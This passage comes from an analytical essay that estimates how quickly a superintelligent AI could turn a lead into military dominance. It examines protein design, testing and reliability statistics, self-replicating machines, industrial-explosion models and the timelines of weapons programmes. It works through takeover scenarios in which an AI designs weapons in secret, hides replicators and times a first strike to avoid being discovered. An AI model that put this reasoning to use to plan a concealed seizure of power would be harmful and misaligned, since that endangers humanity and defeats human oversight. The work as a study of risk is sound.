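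Results also vary between targets in ways that users can't easily foresee. *Evaluating BindCraft for Generative Design of High-Affinity Peptides* reports results from using the program as ordinary users would, without retraining or tuning it. The researchers obtained good peptide binders for the cancer protein MDM2 and for a site on another protein, WDR5, but detected no binding for PD-1/PD-L1, a pair of proteins that many cancer drugs target. The review *Emerging frontiers in protein structure prediction following the AlphaFold revolution* describes the usual procedure as computing thousands of designs and sending a limited number to the laboratory. Computation has taken over most of the searching, but researchers still rely on laboratory tests to find out which designs work.

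Nobody has used these tools to build a general-purpose molecular factory. A protein that sticks to a target does only one job, while a machine like Yudkowsky's would also have to receive instructions, pick up parts, move them and join them in the right order. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that nature already has such machines. Ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins, build a vast range of structures from coded instructions, and algae are solar-powered factories that can double in number in less than a day. These examples prove that microscopic factories are possible, but not how many failed attempts it would take to get from a good protein designer to a new kind of factory. Evolution had billions of years of trials to produce the existing ones.

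The missing factory doesn't refute Yudkowsky's scenario, because he imagined a superintelligence using its knowledge of proteins for thousands of subjective years, whereas AlphaFold's actual users are human biologists with better software. His AI could also design proteins for specific roles in a complex chemical system, which is more than AlphaFold provides. But readers who took protein folding to be the main obstacle should now expect more of the difficulty to lie in the later steps.

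*A Critique of Yudkowsky's Protein Folding Heuristic* makes a fair criticism of the inference that folding must be manageable because living things do it. Evolution kept the proteins that happened to fold, while the general problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. But the paper goes too far in trying to show that the problem is hopeless, because a designer doesn't have to solve every case. Like evolution, it can stick to proteins that fold easily, and the recent success rates suggest that there are plenty of useful ones.

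### Getting more from each experiment

The fullest defence of the few-trials assumption is *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* in the same online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*. The piece starts by conceding that faster thinking shortens only part of the work. If a three-hour shopping trip includes two hours on horseback, a car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the hour in the shop remains.

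The reply is that greater intelligence can also reduce the time spent on experiments. An AI could find the answer to its question in existing data, or devise a quicker test that is just as good. It could run many rough tests in parallel, or combine several in one experiment and separate their effects by calculation. It could also build better instruments. When it couldn't decide between ten theories, it could sometimes design a device that would work whichever was true.

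People already rely more on thought when experiments are expensive. Software engineers experiment constantly because a failed trial costs them little, while the builders of space probes plan for years before a launch and pack in as many instruments as they can. The Human Genome Project finished two years early and $300 million under budget because its scientists kept improving their methods, and they mapped most of the genome in the final two years. Ingenuity eased the bottleneck in both cases, but the genome project still took about thirteen years, and probe builders replace trials in space with tests on the ground, spending much of their time before launch shaking, heating and freezing the parts.

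Yudkowsky makes a more extreme claim about how much a mind can learn from an observation. In his story *That Alien Message*, people study a signal arriving at one bit per second and find revealing patterns in it within hours. He adds that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity as a possible theory by the third frame. The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, disputes this at length. The argument hardly matters for weapons, because any AI with access to a textbook already knows general relativity. It would still have to work out what known laws imply for a particular machine made of particular materials.

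MacAskill and Moorhouse try to measure how much thought can make up for a shortage of laboratories. They adapt a standard economic model in which the growth rate of technology, *g*, depends on thinking (*C*), physical labour and equipment (*P*), and the existing level of technology (*A*):

g = α (C^0.7 × P^0.3)^0.75 × A^−2.4

Here α is a constant, and the last factor reflects ideas getting harder to find. If *P* stays fixed while thinking increases ten-million-fold, the combined research effort inside the brackets still rises about 80,000-fold. This is partly why the authors think a century of technological progress within a decade is more likely than not.

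The formula is generous, though, because it allows research effort to grow without limit in a single laboratory, given enough thinking. The exponent of 0.7 comes from labour's share of research spending today, when scientists and equipment are roughly in balance, and it may be a poor guide to a world with ten million times as much thought per unit of equipment. The authors also consider a case in which the remaining work increasingly consists of experiments that researchers have to run one after another. The same ten-million-fold increase then gives technological growth of about 20 per cent a year. They count 15 per cent as ten times the normal rate, and they concede that the case for a century of progress in a decade "no longer seems clear".

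Their forecast is also about technology as a whole, so rapid progress in mathematics and computing can keep the average high even if drug trials stay slow. But a weapon isn't ready until all its essential parts are. If its explosive needs another year of tests, the weapon will take at least that long, even if its guidance, fuel and casing are finished.

### What a simulation leaves out

The obvious way to avoid a physical test is to simulate it on a computer. Physicists have known the governing equation for ordinary matter since 1926, but solving it exactly is infeasible for all but very small systems, because every electron affects every other. They use approximations instead. The computing time for one common method grows roughly as the cube of the number of electrons. If it takes a minute for 100 electrons, it takes about two years for 10,000, which is still a speck of material far too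 small to see. The time for a more accurate method grows roughly as the fourth power. If it takes 100 minutes for 100 electrons, it would take 19,000 years for 10,000, and even this method can be wrong by several per cent about basic properties of simple crystals.

A superintelligence would probably find better approximations, and AlphaFold shows that a shortcut can exist where direct calculation is out of reach. But AlphaFold replaced new experiments by learning from past ones, whose results had been collected in a public archive of protein structures since 1971. An AI could go a long way by thinking where such a record exists, but even a superintelligence would have little to learn from where nobody has yet built anything similar.

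Later versions of Yudkowsky's scenario are in that second kind of territory. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* quotes one in which the AI ends up with "diamondoid bacteria", self-copying machines made of a diamond-like material instead of protein. *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* argues that a designer of such machines would need completely new experiments on how the parts interact with each other and their surroundings. The author is "pretty certain" that people don't yet know enough to design one that works straight away. An AI might fill some of the gaps by calculation, but it would need measurements to learn which calculations to trust.

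A simulation of silicon usually describes a perfect crystal, but a real piece has impurities, cracks and a history of heating and cooling. Thought alone can't reveal which impurities it contains, though the right instrument might in a few minutes. These measurements have to continue through production because the next batch may be different.

Other tests are slow because the process being tested is slow, as with the engine that has to run for five hundred hours. Metal fatigues, seals dry out, and explosives and batteries change in storage, and testing a thousand copies at once doesn't make any of them age faster. Engineers speed up ageing with heat or vibration, but they need good reason to believe that a month in an oven does the same damage as ten years on a shelf. They may have decades of records to compare if the material is familiar, but they can't be sure about a new one until some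 of it has grown old. A weapon used within weeks of manufacture would avoid most of this problem.

Robots can at least run experiments around the clock. At the A-Lab, in California's Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, robots mix powders, heat them and examine the product with X-rays, while software chooses the recipes and revises them after a failure. In 2023 its developers reported that it had made 41 of 58 targeted compounds in 17 days. The following year, the chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop and several colleagues re-examined the results and concluded that it had made no new materials. They thought the automatic analysis had often mistaken known compounds with a disordered structure for new, ordered ones. A better AI might well have read the X-rays correctly, so the episode doesn't establish a limit on what automated laboratories can do, but it is a reason to be careful with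 counts of successful trials when the system that ran the trials also did the counting.

This leaves a wide range of possible answers, and very little work has been done to narrow it. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that forecasters have thought a lot about how capable AIs might become but very little about how difficult particular technologies are. It proposes choosing one technology, stating how many AIs there are, how fast they think and what equipment they control, and then estimating how long they would need to develop it. If a billion AIs at the level of top human experts could build molecular machines within a few years, much smarter ones surely could too. Nobody has yet produced such an estimate for the mail-order scenario, so "a week" and "thirty years" are both guesses.

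### From a design that works to one that can be trusted

Most of the testing remains to be done after a prototype succeeds. *BoltzGen* describes a search for designs that bind a target, so one success among 15 designs was enough. But a general needs to know whether the next thousand copies of a weapon will work in rain and dust after a rough journey, and one success is little evidence of that.

Statistics gives a simple measure of how little. Suppose that a weapon works with probability *R* each time, and that the trials are independent. The chance of *n* successes in a row is then R^n. To claim with confidence *C* that the reliability is at least *R*, testers need a run of successes so long that a weapon no better than *R* would have a chance of at most 1 − C of achieving it:

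R^n ≤ 1 − C, which gives n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

For 95 per cent confidence in 90 per cent reliability, testers need 29 tests without a failure, since ln(0.05) / ln(0.9) is 28.4. The number rises steeply as they require higher reliability.

| Reliability to be shown with 95% confidence | Successes needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 |

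Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a weapon is at least 90 per cent reliable takes 29 trials without a failure, and showing that it is at least 99 per cent reliable takes 299. If the plan allows for one failure, those numbers rise to 46 and 473. Each extra nine of reliability requires about ten times as many trials. A weapon that is exactly 99 per cent reliable has only about one chance in twenty of getting through 299 trials without a failure. To have a nine in ten chance, it must be about 99.965 per cent reliable.

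Engineers rarely fire 299 missiles to prove reliability, because they have other knowledge to draw on. If an earlier weapon was similar enough for them to fairly count 200 of its successes, they would need only 99 more. They can also test the parts. A weapon with ten independent parts, each 99.9 per cent reliable, is 99 per cent reliable as a whole. Proving that for every part would take about 30,000 successful trials in all, but these might be cheap tests that machines could run side by side on a bench. Measuring a safety margin is often better still. If ten casings all burst at close to twice the pressure they will face in use, engineers learn far more than from ten that merely survived.

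A superintelligence should be very good at getting by with fewer experiments, and the history of nuclear weapons shows how far people can take this. In 1945 the Manhattan Project's scientists trusted the simpler of their two bomb designs enough to use it on Hiroshima without a full test, but they tested the more complicated one in New Mexico first. The United States held its last nuclear test in 1992, and for more than thirty years afterwards it relied on computer models, component tests and the records of over a thousand earlier explosions to judge whether its warheads would work.

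A new weapon doesn't always need hundreds of full trials, because its designer can test parts separately and use the records of older weapons. But these shortcuts depend on knowing how the weapon is likely to fail. Testing parts separately won't reveal that one part overheats its neighbour, and an old weapon's record won't reveal a kind of failure that only the new one has. The more a weapon differs from earlier ones, the less its designer can borrow from them, and the weapons in takeover scenarios are usually very original.

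How reliable a weapon must be depends on who is attacking. A state fighting a war with a new weapon can tolerate failures because it can fire again and its engineers can fix the fault. But the weapon in Bostrom's opening strike has to work the first time, nearly everywhere at once, and the AI can't rehearse the attack at full scale without revealing it.

Suppose the strike has to succeed at 1,000 separate places. If each weapon is 99 per cent reliable, the AI should expect about ten failures, and the chance of no failures is about one in 23,000. For a 90 per cent chance of complete success, each weapon would have to be about 99.99 per cent reliable. Showing that by testing alone would take more than 28,000 successes in a row.

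The AI could get almost the same result by sending two weapons, each 99 per cent reliable, to each place, since both would fail only once in 10,000 attempts. It would then need only the 299 trials, but twice as many weapons. That figure of one in 10,000 is also right only if the two fail independently. If damp air stops one of them, it will probably stop the other, and perhaps every weapon in the same climate.

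## Production: self-replicating machines or factories

A good workshop might be able to make the 2,000 weapons needed to send two to each of 1,000 places, but an attack on all of humanity could take billions. Bostrom's AI can get that many by designing a weapon that copies itself, so the starting stock could be microscopic (p. 97). He imagines the AI spreading these weapons around the world beforehand, too thinly for anyone to detect, and then letting them multiply everywhere at once.

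The starting stock could be tiny. A replicator the size of a bacterium would weigh about a trillionth of a gram, so one for every square metre of the earth's surface, or about 510 trillion of them, would weigh half a kilogram in total. After forty doublings there would be about a gram on each square metre, or some 500 million tonnes worldwide.

Designing a weapon that copies itself includes designing its production. Nobody has to build a separate factory, and once one copy works, the AI only has to wait for it to multiply. The production part of the conversion time shrinks to the number of doublings multiplied by the time each one takes. Bostrom relies on the same process when he suggests that construction with molecular machines could cover the earth "within days or weeks".

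A weapon that copies itself is much harder to design than one built in a factory, such as an artillery shell. It has to find and purify raw materials, power itself and build all its own parts, and it still has to work as a weapon. Bostrom's scenario therefore moves much of the difficulty of production into design and testing.

### Counting the doublings

If a stock doubles at regular intervals, the number of doublings *n* that takes it from a starting mass *m₀* to a final mass *m₁* is

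n = log₂(m₁ / m₀)

Self-replicating machines or factories would need about 23 doublings to grow from 1 tonne to 10 million tonnes, roughly twice the displacement of the whole United States Navy. That would take about 23 days at one doubling a day, or 23 years at one a year.

| Starting stock | Doublings to reach 10 million tonnes | At one a day | At one a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 microgram | 63 | 9 weeks | 63 years |
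| 1 tonne | 23 | 23 days | 23 years |
| 1,000 tonnes | 13 | 13 days | 13 years |
| 1 million tonnes | 3 | 3 days | 3 years |

Self-replicating machines that start from a microgram instead of a tonne need 40 more doublings to reach the same mass. If they double daily, the AI loses less than six weeks and can hide its initial stock in a test tube. If they double yearly, it loses 40 years. A microscopic start is therefore attractive only when copying is very fast. With slow machines, whoever already owns a lot of industry, probably a state, has an enormous advantage.

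### What sets the doubling time

Living things show that fast copying is possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that in ideal conditions fruit flies can double their mass in less than a week, some duckweeds in under 48 hours, and the bacterium *Vibrio natriegens* in less than ten minutes. Those conditions never last. A single bacterium doubling every ten minutes would outweigh the earth in about 22 hours, but it runs out of food long before then.

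Energy sets one limit. A machine can't copy itself faster than it can collect the energy to make the copy, so

copying time ≥ energy needed per kilogram ÷ usable power per kilogram of machine

Smelting aluminium takes about 15 megawatt-hours of electricity per tonne. Suppose a replicator needs the same energy per tonne of copies and turns a fifth of average sunlight into useful work, or about 40 watts per square metre. A one-kilogram machine covering a square metre would need about 16 days to collect enough energy to copy itself. A ten-gram machine of the same area would need less than four hours. Very thin machines could therefore double quickly, but only until they had covered the ground. After that they would have no new sunlight to collect, and their total mass would grow by a fixed amount each day instead of doubling.

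On the same assumption about energy, the last of the 23 daily doublings would take about a sixth of all the power humanity uses, because it would make five million tonnes of machines in one day. Spread over a year, the same work would need the output of about nine large nuclear reactors.

Almost all of that energy ends up as heat, which the machines have to shed to avoid overheating. Robert Freitas's *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (2000) examines this problem on a planetary scale. "Ecophagy" is his word for tiny replicators turning the living world into copies of themselves, a danger better known as grey goo. He calculated that replicators working slowly enough to warm the earth by only about 4°C would need some 20 months to finish. An AI that didn't care about the climate could let them work faster, up to the temperature at which they failed.

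Replicators also need the right atoms in a usable form. Carbon is in the air everywhere, but a machine would have to process nearly 5,000 cubic metres of air to collect one kilogram of it. A machine that needed a little copper or some rare metal could multiply only where it found the metal or where somebody brought it.

Copying errors matter more than one might expect. Suppose that each machine makes one copy per cycle, that a fraction *s* of the copies work, and that a fraction *d* of the existing machines break down. The number of working machines then grows each cycle by a factor of

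1 + s − d

If every copy works and no machine breaks down, the stock of machines doubles every cycle. If half the copies fail, growth continues, but doubling takes 1.7 cycles. If machines break down as fast as they produce working copies, the stock doesn't grow.

If a self-replicating machine had a billion atoms and any misplaced atom were fatal, an error rate of one atom per billion would leave about 37 per cent of copies working, and the number of machines would double in a little over two cycles. At one error per hundred million atoms, only about one copy in 22,000 would work, and doubling would take about 15,000 cycles, or 41 years at one cycle a day. Most errors probably wouldn't be fatal, and living cells correct many of their own, so a well-designed machine could tolerate a higher error rate. But nobody can estimate a machine's doubling time without knowing how often copying errors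 occur and how many a copy can tolerate.

### Where molecular manufacturing stands

Molecular manufacturing on any useful scale depends on machines making more machines, because a single molecular arm is too slow. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms. An arm that placed a million atoms a second, roughly the speed Drexler analysed, would need 1.6 billion years to assemble that gram. A thousand trillion arms could do it in under a minute, and a single arm that copied itself would reach that number after about 50 doublings.

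Physicists can move individual atoms. In 1989, researchers at IBM used the tip of a microscope to arrange 35 xenon atoms into the company's initials. But moving atoms on a very cold surface is far from building a machine, and nobody has built a general-purpose assembler of the kind Drexler proposed, let alone one that copies itself.

In the early 2000s, Drexler and the chemist Richard Smalley had the best-known dispute over whether anyone could build such machines. Smalley argued that a molecular arm's fingers would be too fat to work among individual atoms and too sticky to let go of them. Drexler answered that his designs had no such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes already guide molecules into place without any. Smalley accepted the biological example but thought machines based on it would work in water and make the sorts of things living cells make, which would exclude Drexler's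 hard, diamond-like structures.

Neither man had an experiment that could settle the matter. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rates or energy efficiency that such systems might reach, which are most of the quantities that determine the doubling time. Bostrom's "days or weeks" is therefore a guess, though it doesn't break any known law of physics and is hard to dismiss because bacteria can double faster than that.

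### Weapons that need an industry

Without self-replicating machines, a new weapon may need a whole industry to produce it. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people to develop and make the atomic bomb, and most of them built or operated its plants.

The Manhattan Project spent roughly $1.9 billion, more than 80 per cent of it on two production sites, Oak Ridge in Tennessee for enriched uranium and Hanford in Washington State for plutonium. About 4 per cent went to Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs. The blog post *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"* puts the total at almost 1 per cent of annual American GDP at the time, and reports that when the project ran short of copper, the Treasury lent it about 15,000 tons of silver. Engineers used the silver to wind electromagnets.

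In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner quotes the historian Spencer Weart on how strange it is that hundreds of power plants and thousands of bombs originated with "a few people sitting at laboratory benches". Without those people there would have been no bomb, but laboratory work alone would not have produced one by 1945.

If a superintelligence had provided a complete design for the Hiroshima bomb in 1942, it would not have saved much time, because the bomb would still have had to wait for its uranium. The rest of the bomb was ready by early May 1945, but Oak Ridge, which had been under construction since early 1943, took until July to supply enough uranium.

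A superintelligence might have done better by designing a different uranium enrichment plant at Oak Ridge. Modern gas centrifuges enrich uranium with about a fiftieth of the electricity that the older gaseous diffusion process needed. The Manhattan Project's scientists tried centrifuges and gave up on them. An AI that knew how to make them work could have used a much smaller plant, so better knowledge can reduce the industry a weapon requires as well as the design work. It would still have needed thousands of fast, precise machines and factories capable of making them. The production time a superintelligence saves therefore depends a great deal on whether an easier way of making the weapon exists, and it can't count on finding one.

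### Robots that build robots

Automating the factories is a more general way to speed up production. MacAskill and Moorhouse distinguish a "technology explosion", a large and sustained rise in the rate of technological progress, from an "industrial explosion", a similar rise in the rate at which society expands its physical industry. They expect the technology explosion to cause the industrial one by producing robots that can do almost all skilled manual work.

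At present, a firm that doubles its lathes without hiring more machinists gets little for its money, because it has too few people to work them. If robots could work the lathes and also build more robots, factories, mines and power stations, industry could keep doubling until it ran short of something other than workers.

The economists Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone, so that machines can make more machines, would dramatically raise economic growth. Automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it by itself. This is a problem for anyone who expects a research lead to produce overwhelming output on its own, because the leader may also have to automate its factories.

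MacAskill and Moorhouse offer two rough estimates of how fast self-replicating production could grow. New power stations and high-tech factories take about one to three years to build, although Tesla finished its Shanghai car factory in ten months. If automated factories could copy themselves in two years, and three-quarters of them were used for this, their number would double about every two and a half years. The other estimate assumes a robot that costs $100,000 and does work worth $250,000 a year. Even after running costs, it would pay for itself in less than six months.

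The second estimate is weaker than it looks, because a short payback time explains why investors would want robots, but robots can't be built any faster than suppliers can produce motors, steel and electricity. The paper partly accepts this, since it says that growth might at first depend on how quickly anyone could build the robots.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, has tried to deal with this problem. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses American government tables that record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. He explains the calculation in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*. For an economy with a single product, it comes down to

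g = (1 − a − d) / b

Here *g* is the yearly growth rate, *a* is the share of output that production uses up, *d* is the share that replaces worn-out equipment, and *b* is the capital needed for each unit of yearly output. With invented values of 0.5 for *a*, 0.1 for *d* and 1 for *b*, growth is 0.4 a year and output doubles in about 1.7 years. Binder solves the same problem for all industries together, looking for the mix of steel, machinery, construction and so on that can reproduce itself fastest.

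Binder estimates a doubling time of 1.2 years if plants run as hard as they would in a national emergency, and nine months if they never stop. These figures allow for robots at $30,000 each, more expensive mining, and delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings, and they assume that the economy reinvests all its output. If people consume a plausible share of that output, the doubling times rise to about 2.2 and 1.2 years. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, Binder also considers cheaper, shorter-lived buildings and production methods from earlier decades, and his central estimate falls to between four and eight months.

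Robots are a small part of what limits the growth of production, and making them cheaper would barely speed it up. Binder thinks a $30,000 robot working round the clock could pay for itself in six weeks, but the economy he models takes about a year to double because it also has to build power stations, steel mills and everything else. If robots cost ten times as much, and replacing workers took ten times as much computing, output would still double in just over two years with plants working today's hours.

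These are doubling times for an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's American economy produces many haircuts and restaurant meals but comparatively few machine tools. Binder expects total production to take several years to double after full automation becomes possible. Electricity production would double in about four years and again in the next two.

This weakens one of his military arguments, that a two-year head start in a doubling economy means four times the production. The argument is right once output doubles every year. But on his estimates, if a country got its head start at the beginning of the process, its rival would be catching up before the leader's electricity supply had doubled once.

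Binder deliberately leaves out new technology, so a superintelligence could do better than his figures if it found faster ways to make steel or construct buildings. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world*, a conversation between the researchers Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill, covers the case for weekly doubling times. It divides the industrial explosion into three phases. AI first directs human workers, and then self-reproducing robot industry takes over. The last phase is molecular manufacturing, which is where Bostrom's AI starts.

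Several things could make Binder's estimates too optimistic. He assumes the necessary AI and robotics research is already done. The estimate he uses for the computing power needed to replace a human brain could be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction. Replacing fossil fuels with solar power or nuclear plants would push the doubling time towards two years. A reader of the first part thought advanced chips might be the main bottleneck, because the industry is complex and slow to expand. Binder was sceptical, since chips account for little of the capital, but he admitted he hadn't looked into it in detail and that a bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger sector.

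An EA Forum user who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth* (2026), an interview with Binder, wrote that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". That seems right, because Binder's tables are good evidence that materials and machinery don't rule out yearly doubling, but they don't show whether the robots will be good enough or whether governments will let people build the factories.

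### Missiles and drones

Binder argues that an automated economy would outproduce any rival in every kind of weapon. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists a similar assumption behind the case for an AI race, that a massive economic and technological lead becomes military superiority. Current weapons production suggests that this conversion can be very slow for some weapons and surprisingly fast for others.

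The PAC-3 MSE, an interceptor missile fired from Patriot launchers to destroy incoming missiles, costs about $4 million. Its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, delivered 620 in 2025. In January 2026 the company and the US government agreed on a plan to raise output from about 600 a year to 2,000 over seven years. At that rate, output would double every four years, even though the design is finished and customers urgently want more.

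Part of the delay comes from suppliers. Boeing makes the seeker, the radar in each interceptor's nose that guides it to the target. In 2024 Reuters reported that a shortage of seekers had held up a plan to produce more of the missiles in Japan, and that Boeing's new production lines would not be running until 2027. Only a few firms make the rocket motors. Suppliers were reluctant to pay for new factories until the government promised to keep buying, which is why the agreement covers seven years.

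Data for a larger sector could obscure a bottleneck such as a seeker shortage. The American tables combine guided missiles and space vehicles in a single entry, so a calculation based on them would not show that one component was limiting production.

Ukraine's small attack drones are at the other extreme. The common type, which a pilot steers through a video link, costs a few hundred dollars. According to Ukrainian officials, monthly output rose from about 20,000 in early 2024 to about 200,000 in early 2025, doubling roughly every three and a half months. The defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million in 2025. Manufacturers said they could make more if the government could afford them. They depended heavily on China for motors, batteries and other parts.

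Those workshops, with human workers, doubled their output much faster than Binder's automated economy would. They could do this because they were assembling parts that a huge electronics industry could already make. Production of one item can grow very quickly while it uses only a small share of its suppliers' output. Once it needs most of that output, it can't grow faster than its suppliers do.

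A superintelligence would presumably notice this and design weapons around parts that are already plentiful. It could also try to design a seeker that an ordinary phone factory could make. This may be the most realistic way for better design to speed up production, and it needs neither replicators nor a robot economy. But the resulting weapons would have to be good enough, and thousands of cheap drones cannot replace an interceptor against an incoming ballistic missile.

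MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that one deadly insect-sized drone for every person on earth would fit into a single large aircraft hangar, and suggest that somebody could therefore build them quickly and in secret. But the size of the hangar is a poor measure of the work involved, since each drone needs a motor, a battery, a sensor and an explosive charge. At the rate Ukraine planned for 2025, building ten billion drones would take about 2,200 years. If output doubled every year, it would take a little over eleven years. The world's phone makers, who produce more than a billion handsets a year, might manage it in under a decade if they were given the whole job. A government could arrange that much more easily than an AI with one helper could.

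## Deployment time and the length of the lead

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the United States took more than five months to assemble about half a million troops and their equipment in the Gulf region and begin its air campaign. Diplomacy took up part of that time, and in November President Bush decided to nearly double the force. But the United States was mostly moving tanks and other equipment it already had, the crews were already trained, Saudi Arabia had modern ports, and Iraq did not attack the ships.

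A missile that is ready in its silo can reach another continent in about half an hour, but engineers first have to dig the silo, install the missile and connect it to a command system. A laboratory with a new weapon would face a delay of this kind after finishing design, testing and most of production. The whole process would take too long if rivals could catch up or interfere before it was finished.

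### What Bostrom's dates measure

Bostrom estimates how far the follower trailed the leader in six technology races between the United States and the Soviet Union (pp. 80–82).

| Technology | First | Second | Gap in months | What the dates mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | US, 1945 | USSR, 1949 | 49 | First test |
| Fusion bomb | US, 1952 | USSR, 1953 or 1955 | 36 | First test |
| Satellite launch | USSR, 1957 | US, 1958 | 4 | First success |
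| Human launch | USSR, 1961 | US, 1961 | 1 | First flight |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) | US, 1959 | USSR, 1960 | 4 | Deployment |
| Several warheads on one missile (MIRV) | US, 1970 | USSR, 1975 | 60 | Probably deployment |

He specifies deployment only for the ICBM, and in that case which country led depends on whether one compares tests or deployments. The Soviet Union first flew an ICBM successfully in August 1957, about fifteen months before the United States flew one over its full range, but it deployed its first ICBM four months after the United States did. Deployment initially gave the Soviet Union very little capability, since it still had only a handful of ICBMs ready to fire in the autumn of 1961.

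The fusion bomb gap also depends on which Soviet bomb counts as the first real one. It is 36 months for the 1955 bomb but only nine for the 1953 bomb, which got less of its power from fusion. Bostrom explains the difference in a note and calls all six figures very approximate.

A bigger problem is that these gaps measure the time between two finishing dates, so they don't show how long conversion took on either side. The Manhattan Project took about three years, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after starting an all-out effort, but nobody could work out either duration from the 49 months between the first American and Soviet tests.

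Bostrom uses the gaps to judge whether two projects would go through takeoff at the same time. He notes that the gaps are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. The comparison suits that purpose and also gives a rough idea of how long rivals take to copy each other, but it doesn't help estimate how much the leader could build in the meantime.

He suggests that mathematical inventions may be closer to AI than bombs and rockets are, because they need no new physical infrastructure (p. 80). British government cryptographers, for example, had the main ideas of public-key encryption in the early 1970s, some years before academics published them. The comparison may well fit an AI project, but a weapon designed by the AI would need new physical infrastructure.

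The same gap appears in Bostrom's example of a moderate takeoff (pp. 82–83). Two projects each need a year to get from human level to strong superintelligence, and one starts six months before the other. Each project reaches the crossover, the point at which the AI contributes more to its own improvement than everyone outside it does, after nine months. The leader is therefore strongly superintelligent in month 12, while the follower reaches the crossover in month 15 and strong superintelligence in month 18. Bostrom concludes that the leader would have a decisive strategic advantage in month 12.

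His timeline ends before anyone has built a weapon. At that point the leader has six months until the follower is equally intelligent, and if it needs a new weapon to win, it still has to start making one. The lead may also be shorter than six months by then. Katja Grace observed that before the crossover most of an AI's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. A follower that can use the same outside research might close part of the gap during the first nine months.

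### A simple test

Let *T* be the conversion time and *L* the usable lead. The leader gets its weapon in time only if

T < L

If rivals discover the work after a time *d*, and need a further time *R* to stop it, the leader also needs

T − d < R

If the usable lead is six months, or 26 weeks, a weapon that takes three weeks to convert passes the first test with 23 weeks to spare. If rivals notice after one week, they have two weeks to act before the weapon is ready. That is probably too little time for a government that first has to find out what is going on, argue about it and plan an attack, but it is enough for one that already has missiles aimed at the laboratory.

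A weapon that takes three years to deploy would be ready two and a half years after a six-month lead ended. Even with a five-year lead, the leader would have to keep the work secret for the first two and a half years if rivals could respond within six months of discovering it.

Secrecy is much harder to keep for three years than for three weeks. If rivals have a 2 per cent chance of discovering the work in any given week, the leader has a 94 per cent chance of getting through three weeks unnoticed but only about a 4 per cent chance of getting through three years. The weekly chance wouldn't be constant, though. It would jump when construction began, and it might be lower for a project that had stayed hidden for a year, since that project might be unusually well hidden.

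A reasonable objection to comparing *T* with a lead in AI is that the follower has to build the weapon too. If the leader is six months ahead and both need three years, the leader has the weapon in month 36 and the follower in month 42, so the leader has it alone for six months. Conversion time alone doesn't use up the lead if copying is the only danger.

However, the follower also has a superintelligence for the last thirty months before the leader's weapon is ready. It can look for a defence, design a different weapon that is quicker to build, or help its government wreck the leader's factory. The usable lead ends when the first of these succeeds. It could be longer than the lead in AI, or much shorter if the follower can wreck the factory with bombs it already has.

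### How long weapons actually take

The best recent figures are in the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), an audit of the costliest American weapon programmes by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress. Forty-three major programmes had reached "initial operational capability", which usually means that some units have the system and can operate and maintain it. They took an average of 132 months, or eleven years, from programme start. Another 17 had not yet reached it and expected to take an average of 149 months.

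An average of eleven years is 22 times as long as a six-month lead, and it doesn't include most of the production. A few units with a new missile could not defeat a major power. But these programmes are far from typical of military purchases. They include submarines, aircraft carriers and satellites, and none was run as if the country's survival depended on finishing quickly.

Many of the delays are bureaucratic. GAO criticises the practice of fixing requirements years in advance and then working through the stages in sequence, which risks delivering a weapon that is already obsolete. In a separate report in June 2026, GAO also blamed the budget system, because it rewards officials for committing money quickly, before another programme can take it, and often measures success by spending. A frightened government could remove many of these delays by decree, and an AI acting for itself would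 have no procurement office to delay it.

Other delays come from not knowing how to make something work. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of the 40 programmes on the Pentagon's faster route, which is meant to take no more than five years, began with immature technologies. Several finished without producing a weapon the military could field. By contrast, the F-15EX fighter, a new version of an aircraft that first flew in 1972, entered with mature technologies and reached full-rate production within five years.

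A superintelligence might save a lot of time by solving the engineering problems before the programme started, although its engineers would still need tests to find out whether it had. It could do less to speed up building a shipyard, machining thousands of parts, running an engine for its intended life or carrying heavy equipment across an ocean. A presidential order can't shorten these jobs, although better methods can.

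Past emergencies give some idea of how much time is left once money and official permission are no longer the problem.

| Weapon | From start to first use or patrol | What already existed |
|---|---|---|
| GBU-28 "bunker buster" bomb, 1991 | Under 4 weeks | Surplus gun barrels, laser guidance |
| Mustang fighter, 1940–1942 | 2 years | An aircraft industry, familiar materials |
| Atomic bomb, 1942–1945 | About 3 years | The basic physics |
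| Polaris submarine missile, 1956–1960 | About 4 years | Nuclear submarines, smaller rockets |

The GBU-28 shows that a conversion time of three or four weeks is possible. During the Gulf War, the US Air Force needed a bomb that could reach deep Iraqi bunkers. Workers began making bomb bodies from old artillery barrels on 1 February 1991, and two aircraft dropped one each on the night of 27 February. But the Air Force needed only two bombs, had the guidance and aircraft ready, and already controlled the sky.

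The Mustang's designers finished the first airframe in 102 days, but the Royal Air Force first flew the aircraft in combat two years after ordering it. Production, modification, shipping and training took most of those two years. A superintelligence that cut the 102 days to one would have saved about three months.

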